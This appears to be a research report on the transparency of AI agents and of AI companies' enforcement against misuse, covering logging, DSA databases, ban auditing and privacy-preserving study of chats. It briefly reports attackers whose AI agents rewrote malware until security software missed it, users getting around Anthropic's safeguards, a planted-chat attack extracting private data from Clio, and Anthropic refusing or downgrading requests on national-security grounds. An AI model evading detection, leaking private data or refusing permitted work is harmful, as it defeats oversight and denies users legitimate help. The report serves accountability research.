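Regulators might need routine access to some names as well. The US futures regulator collects identifying information on traders whose positions exceed a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar threshold could cover agents that move large sums without identifying people whose agents make small purchases, such as a printer.

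Researchers currently have no clear right to these records, because purchases on other companies' sites seem to fall outside ChatGPT's designation under the DSA. Researchers can protect users' privacy by giving agents test tasks, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes, but those tasks do not show what happens to real users. The paper argues that governments should support agent identifiers and other measures that would give outside researchers something to analyse.

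### Why a random sample misses rare failures

A company could reduce the amount of data it keeps by storing a random sample. Suppose an agent service runs 1 million tasks a day and keeps 0.1% of them, or 1,000. A failure that affects one task in 100,000 would happen ten times a day. The number that researchers could expect to find in each day's sample is:

1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

The sample would contain one such failure every 100 days on average, by which time about 1,000 will have occurred in total. After 100 days, there is still a 37% chance that the sample contains none. Researchers would have to wait about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A failure that affects one task in 1,000 would appear in the sample about once a day, so the sample works well for detecting common problems.

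Increasing the sample to 10% would catch the rare failure about once a day, but the company would have to keep records of 100,000 tasks a day, nearly all of them uneventful. It would be more efficient to keep the smaller sample and add every task that someone has a reason to examine. A complaint from a user or an affected website, a disputed payment, or an alert from the company's own monitoring could each trigger a report. If these reports covered only a fifth of the failures, researchers would have about 200 cases after 100 days instead of one.

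Reports cannot replace the random sample, however, because people don't report harm they haven't noticed. Researchers also need ordinary tasks for comparison.

For this to work, the full log must still exist when the report arrives. The company could keep every log for a limited time, then delete those that are neither in the sample nor connected to a report. Thirty days would often be enough for a disputed purchase, but might not have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI may not have documented until 54 days after it happened.

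### Surveillance, secrets and cost

The privacy objection is serious because an instruction can reveal more than the action. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that would suit a medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Services could combine their records and track the user across the internet if they all saw the same agent identifier. Governments could do the same through the few companies that run most agents. Attackers who obtained the logs could use them to pick out valuable targets.

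Designers can reduce these risks. An agent can prove that it has permission to do something without revealing who gave the permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting a shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it. The central log could also store only a digital fingerprint of a conversation and leave the text elsewhere. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that even a fingerprint reveals that the conversation took place and when.

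*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent only when there is a reason to. An investigator places a distinctive phrase, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches for the session in which it appears. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and the paper describes others designed to survive paraphrasing. This method avoids registering every agent or constantly revealing users' identities. But it works best while an agent is still active, so it is poorly suited to investigating a purchase from last month.

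These measures answer the objection fairly well for purchases, because the shop and the bank already record them. They are less convincing for agents that search for medical advice or housing. A company should perhaps keep no more than totals and a small protected sample for those agents.

Businesses worry about their own secrets too. A competitor could learn from a purchasing agent's log which suppliers a firm uses and how much it pays. Some companies that offer language models already promise business customers not to keep their inputs and outputs, although in 2023 Google still stored logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise. Protecting secrets is a good reason to keep prices and instructions out of public view, but it does not justify withholding the number of purchases that exceeded a user's limit, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

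Storage is a smaller problem if companies keep only a sample of their logs. If the full log of a task took up one megabyte, the service in the example would produce a terabyte a day. Keeping everything for 90 days would take 90 terabytes, while a 0.1% sample would add only a gigabyte a day. Long tasks would need more space, and somebody would have to remove private details and answer requests for access. The cost of that work is a better argument for exempting small deployers than the price of storage.

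### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download certain AI models and run an agent on their own computer, with no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that deployers would still be able to log a large share of agents, because the most capable models were then available only through them. This argument weakens as downloadable models improve. People who want to cause harm also have the most reason to avoid being logged.

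Other parties could fill part of the gap. Cloud companies could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to show that they keep records. Banks and shops could refuse agents without an identifier, at least for risky actions. But cloud companies might learn sensitive things about their customers, and users might have to rely on a few approved suppliers. The paper suggests free, open-source identifiers as a remedy, and cites Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that helped spread secure web connections by giving websites free certificates.

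An agent could still avoid the checks by using a website as a person would. The shop would then have an ordinary customer record, with no sign that an agent was involved, but it could still report any harm the agent caused. According to the 2025 paper, such reports may be the only source of information about agents that people run themselves. A record of agents' actions should therefore accept entries from affected websites as well as from deployers, even when an entry has no agent identifier.

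## Could outsiders check how AI companies act against misuse?

Shops and banks can record what an agent bought, but usually only an AI company can see how it deals with users who break its rules. Misuse differs from an agent going wrong by itself because it begins with a person, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write love letters to victims. To judge how well a company deals with such people, an outsider would need to know how many of its bans were right and how many offenders it missed.

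### The DSA Transparency Database

The nearest existing model covers social networks, online shops and other platforms. The DSA requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a "statement of reasons". The largest platforms have also had to file each statement in a public database since September 2023, and smaller ones since February 2024. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that outsiders had little information about individual decisions before the database opened.

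Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, describe the main fields, which the invented entry below fills in.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of a post |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Category | Scams and fraud |
| Type of content | Video |
| Date of the content | 3 March 2026 |
| Date of the decision | 5 March 2026 |
| What prompted the decision | The platform's own checks |
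| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Partly |

The entry contains neither the video nor a link to it. This protects whoever posted the video, but a reader cannot judge whether it was really a scam.

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms said that 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Most entries have little to do with speech. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA*, a condensed version of the data, shows that Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of entries a month for products it has delisted.

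Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks filed in the first 100 days with the networks' own transparency reports. TikTok marked 95% of its removals as automated in its entries, but gave a figure of 45% in its report, which covered a partly overlapping period. X filed 466,400 entries in the 100 days, but reported 2.05 million actions in 54 days. It marked every decision in its entries as made without automation, but said in its report that it had automated about three-quarters of its actions on accounts. It also recorded every decision in its entries as made on the day the content appeared, and 99.8% of them as concerning AI-generated media.

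Comparing platforms was no easier. A platform that removes a nude photograph can file it under pornography or under content outside the "scope of platform service". Two platforms' pornography totals may therefore differ because they have different users, different rules or just different ways of categorizing removals.

The Commission tried to fix some of this in July 2025 by giving platforms common templates for their reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison with 630 million entries from the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and the two columns should match.

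| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
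| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report counted about 176 times as many actions as the company filed in the database. X had some of the best reports of the eight platforms and by far the worst database entries, which led Trujillo and colleagues to suspect that separate teams produce the two. Even matching figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because the same company supplies both. Facebook's totals are close, but its report describes a great deal of automation, while none of its database entries describes a fully automated decision.

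The database has still been useful, because nobody could have found these contradictions from the reports alone. But an AI company could file billions of entries and leave outsiders unsure what it had done. Both studies recommend requiring more fields and recording separately whether a platform acted against a post or an account. The second change would matter even more for chatbots, where the main penalty is a ban.

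OpenAI may not have to file entries for ChatGPT, because the database collects entries from online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

### What AI companies publish instead

AI companies publish some totals, along with threat reports, which are case studies of people they have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) appeared in February, two years after the company began the series. By October, at least four more reports had followed, each on one or two operations. These operations included a scam centre in Cambodia, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and the fake journalists and think tank described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*.

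Anthropic reports less often but covers more in each report. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted over about eight months in seven areas, from hacking to weapons development. Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, which cover AI misuse as part of their wider work on hacking and espionage.

#### How companies choose their cases

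Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing such cases is sensible for warning other companies about new methods, but readers can't learn from them how common those methods are.

The same problem affects Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of these attackers that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. But Anthropic picked accounts that it had enough detail to assess thoroughly. Attackers who use AI for more of their work probably leave more detail behind, so the sample may overstate how dangerous the average attacker is.

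Companies may also have a stake in the cases they choose to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills, at a time when OpenAI needed many more data centres. The other was linked to a network claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI calls "entirely false". OpenAI acknowledges that neither campaign attracted much attention. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent editor might have chosen different cases.

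#### What outsiders can check

Readers can best check the parts of an operation that happened in public. OpenAI's report on the Chinese campaigns includes screenshots of posts on X, and X had suspended some of the accounts without relying on OpenAI's assessment. But OpenAI's conclusion that one group probably worked for a private company serving Chinese provincial governments is based largely on prompts and documents that only OpenAI holds. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in either group.

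In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described efforts to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Journalists could check this by contacting the academics. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely presented them as affiliated with it.

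Anthropic's September report lists technical traces of some attacks, which security teams can look for on their own networks. One case involved Russian spies who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July. Its account supports Anthropic's, but the two may not be fully independent because Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies.

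#### The published totals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. OpenAI's equivalent page, *Trust & transparency*, has no count of banned accounts. It does show that OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079. Neither page gives a denominator, such as the number of uploaded images checked, so readers cannot turn these counts into rates.

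Both companies also publish reports under the DSA. OpenAI's covers actions in the EU, including account terminations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of its Claude chatbot that fall under the law, and warns that the official templates do not always suit this kind of service.

| Publication | What it counts | How often | Which cases | What outsiders can check |
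|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat reports | Operations | At least five from February to October 2026 | Those OpenAI selects | Public posts and websites, but not prompts |
| Anthropic's threat reports | Operations | Three in 2025, then September 2026 | The "most notable and novel" | Traces of attacks, but not conversations |
| Anthropic's ban figures | Accounts, appeals and overturned bans | Every six months | All bans | Almost nothing |
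| OpenAI's child-safety figures | Reports and pieces of content | Every six months | All reports to the clearing house | The clearing house can confirm the number |
| The companies' DSA reports | Moderation actions in the EU | Yearly so far | Those covered by the law | Whether the tables agree with each other |

### Why a count of bans says little

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the next six months (Anthropic, 2025). The January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many.

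The jump could mean that misuse had grown, that detection had improved, or that the same people kept opening new accounts after each ban. Anthropic's page does not break down the total by reason, so an account opened from an unsupported country counts the same as one used to write malware. In August 2025 the page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, but later editions added the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so the later totals may include bans that the earlier ones left out.

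A ban count also leaves out what the model did before the ban. One of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on a dissident, and the model refused. The other asked for a system to monitor online opinion and received about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. Someone assessing OpenAI's safeguards would want to know about both responses.

#### Estimating how many misusers a company catches

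Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts and has 10 million others. Auditors review a random sample of 400 bans and find that 20 were wrong, or 5%. They also review 2,000 random accounts that the company did not ban and find two misusers, or 0.1%. They can then estimate how much misuse the company catches:

- Correct bans: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- Missed misusers: 0.1% of 10 million = 10,000
- Share of misusers caught: 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 10,000) = 49%

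The count of 10,000 bans would have been the same if the company had missed 100 misusers or a million.

The 49% is a rough estimate because it depends on finding two misusers in a sample of 2,000. By chance, the auditors could easily have found none or five. With a 95% confidence range, the company could have missed anywhere from about 1,200 to 36,000 misusers, and could be catching between about 21% and 89% of them. A regulator could not tell from this whether the company was doing well or badly.

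Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where they expect to find misuse. Suppose 100,000 of the unbanned accounts have a warning sign, such as a complaint or a payment card shared with a banned user. The auditors review 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 9.9 million. They find 90 misusers in the first sample and none in the second.

The auditors must weight each result by the size of its group. Otherwise, they would extrapolate from 90 misusers in 2,000 accounts to 450,000 in total. Their weighted estimate is that the company missed about 9,000 misusers among the suspicious accounts, with a lower bound of about 7,300. The company therefore catches at most about 57% of misusers, so the same number of reviews has lowered the upper bound from 89%.

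The bottom of the range barely changes. Finding no misusers among 1,000 ordinary accounts cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 more missed misusers. To narrow the range, the auditors need a much larger sample of ordinary accounts. If they reviewed 30,000 and found three misusers, they would estimate about 1,000 missed among ordinary accounts and 10,000 overall. The estimated share caught would again be about 49%, but the range would narrow to roughly 43% to 55%. Reviewing so many accounts by hand would be expensive, so software would probably have to do the first check, and the auditors would need to test how much misuse it missed.

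Reviewers could also make mistakes. If they wrongly labelled one innocent account in a thousand as misuse, they would find, on average, two "misusers" in the original sample of 2,000 even if there were none. At least two people should therefore review each apparent case, preferably without knowing whether the company had banned the account.

One overall percentage could still mislead. A company that catches nearly all its spammers but none of the few people trying to build weapons would have an excellent score. Auditors would need separate estimates for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, along with the time between the first violation and the ban. Because random samples can miss rare cases, auditors would also have to test the company's detection with staged attempts.

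#### Platforms already report similar figures

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly violations, and recall is the share of all violations that a system catches. In the example they are 95% and 49%. The DSA's new reporting templates for platforms include both measures. Trujillo and colleagues report that Facebook stated a precision of 96% and a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, so by its own account the system missed almost half of the violations.

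YouTube reported that its moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, its systems missed 998 violations in every thousand. Both figures can be true, because a system that approves nearly everything will usually be right if nearly everything is harmless. YouTube may also have calculated recall in an unusual way. Outsiders can't tell from the database, because it doesn't contain the content they would need to repeat the calculation.

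AI companies could publish the same two measures for their bans. The measures would be credible only if outside auditors drew the samples themselves and saw enough of the conversations to judge them, with safeguards for users' privacy.

### People banned by mistake

Losing an account can deprive a person of months of saved work or shut down a business that depends on the model. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can appeal through a form and that many can still log in to export their data. OpenAI accepts appeals by email, but its *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company "may" tell users the reasons for its decision. Users who aren't told the reasons will struggle to show that the decision was wrong.

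Anthropic's figures suggest that mistakes are fairly common among the bans that people contest. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. In the next six months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. The rate may have risen because Anthropic was making more mistakes or because it had become more willing to correct them.

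Neither percentage is the rate of wrong bans, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. Most offenders have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users will also have given up or opened another account. The 42,000 overturned bans are therefore probably a minimum for the number of wrong bans. A random audit would measure the rate much better, and fairly cheaply. In the example above, reviewing 400 bans was enough to show that between about 3% and 8% were wrong.

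Auditors would also have to decide what counts as a wrong ban. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's key for accessing AI models and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Blocking the key was right, but its owner was a victim. Recording the owner as a misuser would be unfair, and recording the ban as a mistake would make Anthropic's detection look worse than it was.

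In the EU, users of online platforms can take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms over one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People are more likely to pursue a case they expect to win, so the 52% figure does not mean platforms get half of all their decisions wrong.

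Account suspensions have been the hardest cases for outside reviewers. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of them, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content that reviewers need. Appeals to an outside body against AI companies could fail in the same way, because nearly all the evidence is in private conversations. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold evidence in an appeal than in a random audit, since the person appealing can agree to let a reviewer read their conversations. The company would have to keep the relevant conversations until the deadline for an appeal had passed.

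### Would disclosure teach offenders?

AI companies have good reason not to publish exactly how they detect misuse. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts, and kept backup accounts in case they lost some. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report had AI agents that tested their malware against security software and rewrote it until the software could not detect it. Attackers like these would quickly exploit a list of the phrases or patterns that lead to a ban.

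The objection is much weaker for totals and error rates. Knowing that 5% of a company's bans were wrong doesn't help a fraudster. The companies also describe offenders' methods at length in their threat reports, which suggests they think the benefits of warning others often outweigh the risk.

Figures on how much misuse a company misses are more sensitive. If a company admitted that it caught only a tenth of the people seeking help with malware, more of them might try. The company could give these figures to a regulator immediately and publish them some months later, after it has had time to improve its detection. Anthropic already publishes with a similar delay, since some of the activity in its September report dates from the previous December. The delay should have a fixed limit, so that a company can't withhold the figures indefinitely by failing to fix the weakness.

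Companies could also limit what offenders learn by using broad categories, such as labelling a public entry "fraud" without revealing how they detected it. But a category can be too broad to be informative. The most common violation in the DSA database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". In the early data, YouTube gave 83% of its entries the keyword "other" because it had not finished matching its rules to the official list. Public categories should at least separate fraud, hacking, influence campaigns, child abuse, weapons and breaches of the rules on where people may use the service.

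Vetted researchers could see the rest, including the thresholds at which a company's software flags an account and the log of changes to those thresholds. They would need these details to tell whether a sudden rise in bans, like Anthropic's, came from more misuse or from a stricter setting. The DSA provides for this kind of access, but the access was slow to start, which suggests that AI companies' enforcement records would need a quicker procedure.

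Secrecy also affects people who have done nothing wrong. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic faced a backlash in June 2026 for rejecting requests or passing them to a weaker model on national security grounds, and then agreed to tell users when this happened. These notices may help attackers test the limits, but without them a legitimate security researcher could get a worse answer, not know why, and have nothing to appeal.

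## How can researchers study private conversations without exposing users?

An auditor checking whether a ban was right has to read some of the conversations behind it. Researchers who study how people use chatbots face the same privacy problem on a larger scale, because most of their evidence is in chats that users never meant to show anyone. In August 2024, Nicholas described three ways to address this for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Users can donate their own conversations, companies can publish summaries, or companies can let researchers work on the logs directly.

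At that time, Nicholas found, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful figures on how people used its products. Microsoft had come closest, with some high-level research on its Bing Copilot chatbot. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published studies of a million conversations or more, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use its data to study their own questions. But none of these releases lets an outsider read what people wrote.

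### Donated conversations

WildChat is a collection of conversations that anyone can read. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats. The first edition has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyses 100,000 of the English ones. A later edition runs to July 2025.

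WildChat's users visited Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, to use a chatbot for free. They probably differ from people who use ChatGPT at work or ask it about a failing marriage. They also knew that strangers might read what they typed, so some may have taken their most private questions elsewhere. In the later edition, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic that did not look like people chatting, and used only the conversations from before September 2024.

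Donation does not remove the privacy risk either. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes how WildChat's creators used software to remove personal details, then replaced each internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that is the same each time the address appears. Together with details of the user's browser, the hash can suggest which chats came from one person. If one chat mentions a small town and another a rare illness, a reader who connects them may be able to identify the writer. The user's consent also does not cover other people the user complains about, such as a colleague or former husband.

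Researchers could get a more natural record by asking people to donate chats they have already had. Nicholas describes several ways to do this. A company could build a tool that passes a user's history to an approved study, users could download their history and send it in, or volunteers could install a browser extension that copies what they see. In 2024 ChatGPT let users download their chats, and Claude has since added an export feature. Extensions work without the company's help, but the company may object. In 2021 Facebook shut down New York University's Ad Observer, through which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. Facebook said that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the shutdown, but the FTC said it did not.

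Volunteers who donate their chat histories can leave out the embarrassing parts. Someone who asked a chatbot to help write malware is unlikely to send that chat to a university, so donation suits research on ordinary use much better than research on misuse.

### How a company summarises chats by machine

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to find patterns in its users' conversations without employees reading them. These conversations can be private, such as when someone asks Claude whether to declare bankruptcy after an expensive operation.

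1. An AI model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out personal details. The answer might be "advice on medical debt".
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
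4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, such as "Advise on personal bankruptcy".
5. Another model checks each description and removes any group that reveals private information.

Clio then arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "personal finance" and move to narrower topics. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues made up 19,476 conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of public datasets on the work people bring to Claude, also uses Clio.

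OpenAI's main study sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. The company's economists and David Deming of Harvard drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The HBS AI Institute, where Deming is an associate, says that software removed personal details before AI models classified the messages, and that no one on the team saw what users had written.

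Both studies answered questions that the companies had helped to choose. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each wrote questions for about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR did the same for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and gave the researchers the resulting groups and totals. Stanford's team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

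### What outsiders have to take on trust

The outside researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had understood them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so, however trivial the problem. The model also tends to choose severe language, such as calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories with an option for "nothing notable".

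Clio's accuracy score measures only how well it identified topics. Tamkin and colleagues did not test its judgements of how users felt or how Claude behaved, which Oxford's study depends on. Stanford's finding also seems to depend on judging how much was at stake in each task, which is harder than naming a topic.

The researchers could try out their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. But some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted the model's answers. An outside reader could check the model's labels against a few hundred chats from users who had agreed to this, so only those users would give up some privacy.

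Outsiders also depend on Anthropic for the sample. The company left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude, so the results don't cover uses such as an insurer's help desk. METR's sample included only consumers who had let Anthropic train models on their data. Anthropic then removed or edited groups that described how users had got around its safeguards. These made up between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and covered about 3% to 4% of the conversations. There are good reasons not to publish them, but a researcher studying the safeguards would want to see them most.

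The pilot was partly independent. Anthropic could review the write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people break its rules, but it could not block a finding for being unflattering. But Anthropic also picked three groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and decided what data to release. The work began in February, and the first results came out in late August. Anthropic found it slow and expensive, and has not decided how far it can expand the scheme.

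### Can a summary expose someone?

Clio gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its designers relied on several imperfect filters, expecting one to catch details that another missed. In their own check of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could plant chats in the data, and who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could learn the patient's disease in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was nearly always right, and the model meant to catch leaks missed major ones. Kairouz works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, but the experiment used Clio's published design, so others can repeat it.

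Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify people from the pilot's results. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. It considers the planted-chat attack possible but impractical, partly because it announces a sample's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial team did not test for this attack, and that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before Anthropic draws the sample.

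For now, Anthropic's argument about its own pilot is stronger, because the attack works only if the victim's chat is in the sample, and 250,000 conversations are a small part of Claude's traffic. The protection would be much weaker if a company analysed every conversation or let many more researchers design studies.

### Secure environments and added noise

OpenAI's study used a clean room, the kind of locked environment in which researchers analyse the Meta Content Library. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* explains that the researchers could run only pre-approved queries and received results only for groups of at least 100 users.

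A minimum group size does not always hide individuals. Suppose one query counts 130 users in a town who asked about bankruptcy, and a second query, which excludes people who joined on 3 May, counts 129. Both groups meet the minimum, but the difference shows that one person who joined that day asked about bankruptcy. If only one person in the town joined that day, anyone who knows who it was can tell that they asked about bankruptcy.

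Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one person by adding random noise to it. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a parameter that sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so any given result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person is in the data.

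For a count to which each user contributes at most once, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε:

√2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 14

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so it affects small counts a lot and large ones hardly at all.

| True count | Noise as a share of the count | Range that would contain 95% of published figures |
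|---|---|---|
| 5 | 283% | −25 to 35 |
| 40 | 35% | 10 to 70 |
| 4,000 | 0.35% | 3,970 to 4,030 |
| 40,000 | 0.035% | 39,970 to 40,030 |

Rare harms are therefore the hardest to study. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations sampled from one week, or five at most, broke the company's rules on elections. If Anthropic had added this much noise, the published number would have had about a 30% chance of being negative. Even without noise, five cases are too few for a reliable rate, because an expected number anywhere from about two to twelve could produce a count of five by chance.

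A larger sample would help with both problems. At the same rate, 250 million conversations would contain about 5,000 cases, and noise of 14 would be trivial. But software would have to read a thousand times as many people's chats to find them.

A heavy user may have dozens of relevant conversations. If each user can add up to 20 to a count instead of one, the noise has to be 20 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 283. A company can avoid this by counting users instead of conversations, but then it cannot tell whether a harm happened to someone once or every night. The privacy loss also adds up across queries, so ten queries with an ε of 0.1 each can weaken privacy as much as one with an ε of 1. Someone therefore has to limit the queries, and a researcher who wants to split the data by country, age and month will quickly reach the limit or be left with very small counts.

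This kind of noise works better for numbers than for written descriptions, which is why Clio does not use it. Some newer systems, such as Urania, offer a formal privacy guarantee for summaries of chats, and Annamalai and colleagues doubt that anything less will be enough.

### Social Science One

Facebook's attempt to share data with academics shows that this can take a long time and go badly. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to let researchers study how people interacted with posts and links (The New York Times, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021). Two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded Social Science One to run it. The organisation would choose the researchers, and Facebook would have no right to approve their findings.

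King and Persily expected to have the data ready in about two months, but it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating over Facebook's increasingly cautious reading of EU privacy law and its FTC settlement. They had planned to protect users by supplying totals for each link, vetting the researchers and monitoring every analysis. Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, wanted differential privacy as well. King and Persily called the compromise "a technological solution to a political problem". They thought the company was wrong about the law but understood why it would not take the risk.

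The dataset eventually covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. It showed how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age and other characteristics. The noise added to the view counts had a standard deviation of 2,228, according to *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022). That is about 0.2% of the count for a link with a million views in one of these categories, but 45% for a link with 5,000.

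Researchers who ignored the noise could get seriously wrong answers. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* warns that the noise can weaken a real relationship, exaggerate it or even reverse its direction, and offers methods to correct for this. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* notes that differential privacy also made it hard to provide basic descriptive statistics, such as the spread of each variable, which many researchers had requested.

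The dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares, which distorted it in a different way. Fake news gets more public shares per viewer than other links, so it passed the threshold more often. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an *Addendum* to their earlier study, compared the dataset with a representative panel. Fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks on links from Facebook in December 2018, but 7% of those in the dataset.

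Their first estimate from the dataset had been 10%, because Facebook had made a much bigger mistake. In September 2021 the company admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. Fabio Giglietto, the Urbino researcher who later lost access to CrowdTangle, noticed the problem when he compared the data with a report on popular posts Facebook had just published, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. The omission was probably an accident, because it had made Facebook look worse than it was.

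Differential privacy limited what researchers could learn about any one user, but it gave them no way to detect that half the users were missing from the data. Giglietto could find the error because Facebook had published a second set of figures. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could compare their results with Anthropic's Economic Index, but the same tool produced both, so the comparison might not reveal an error in the tool.

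### ChatGPT logs in court

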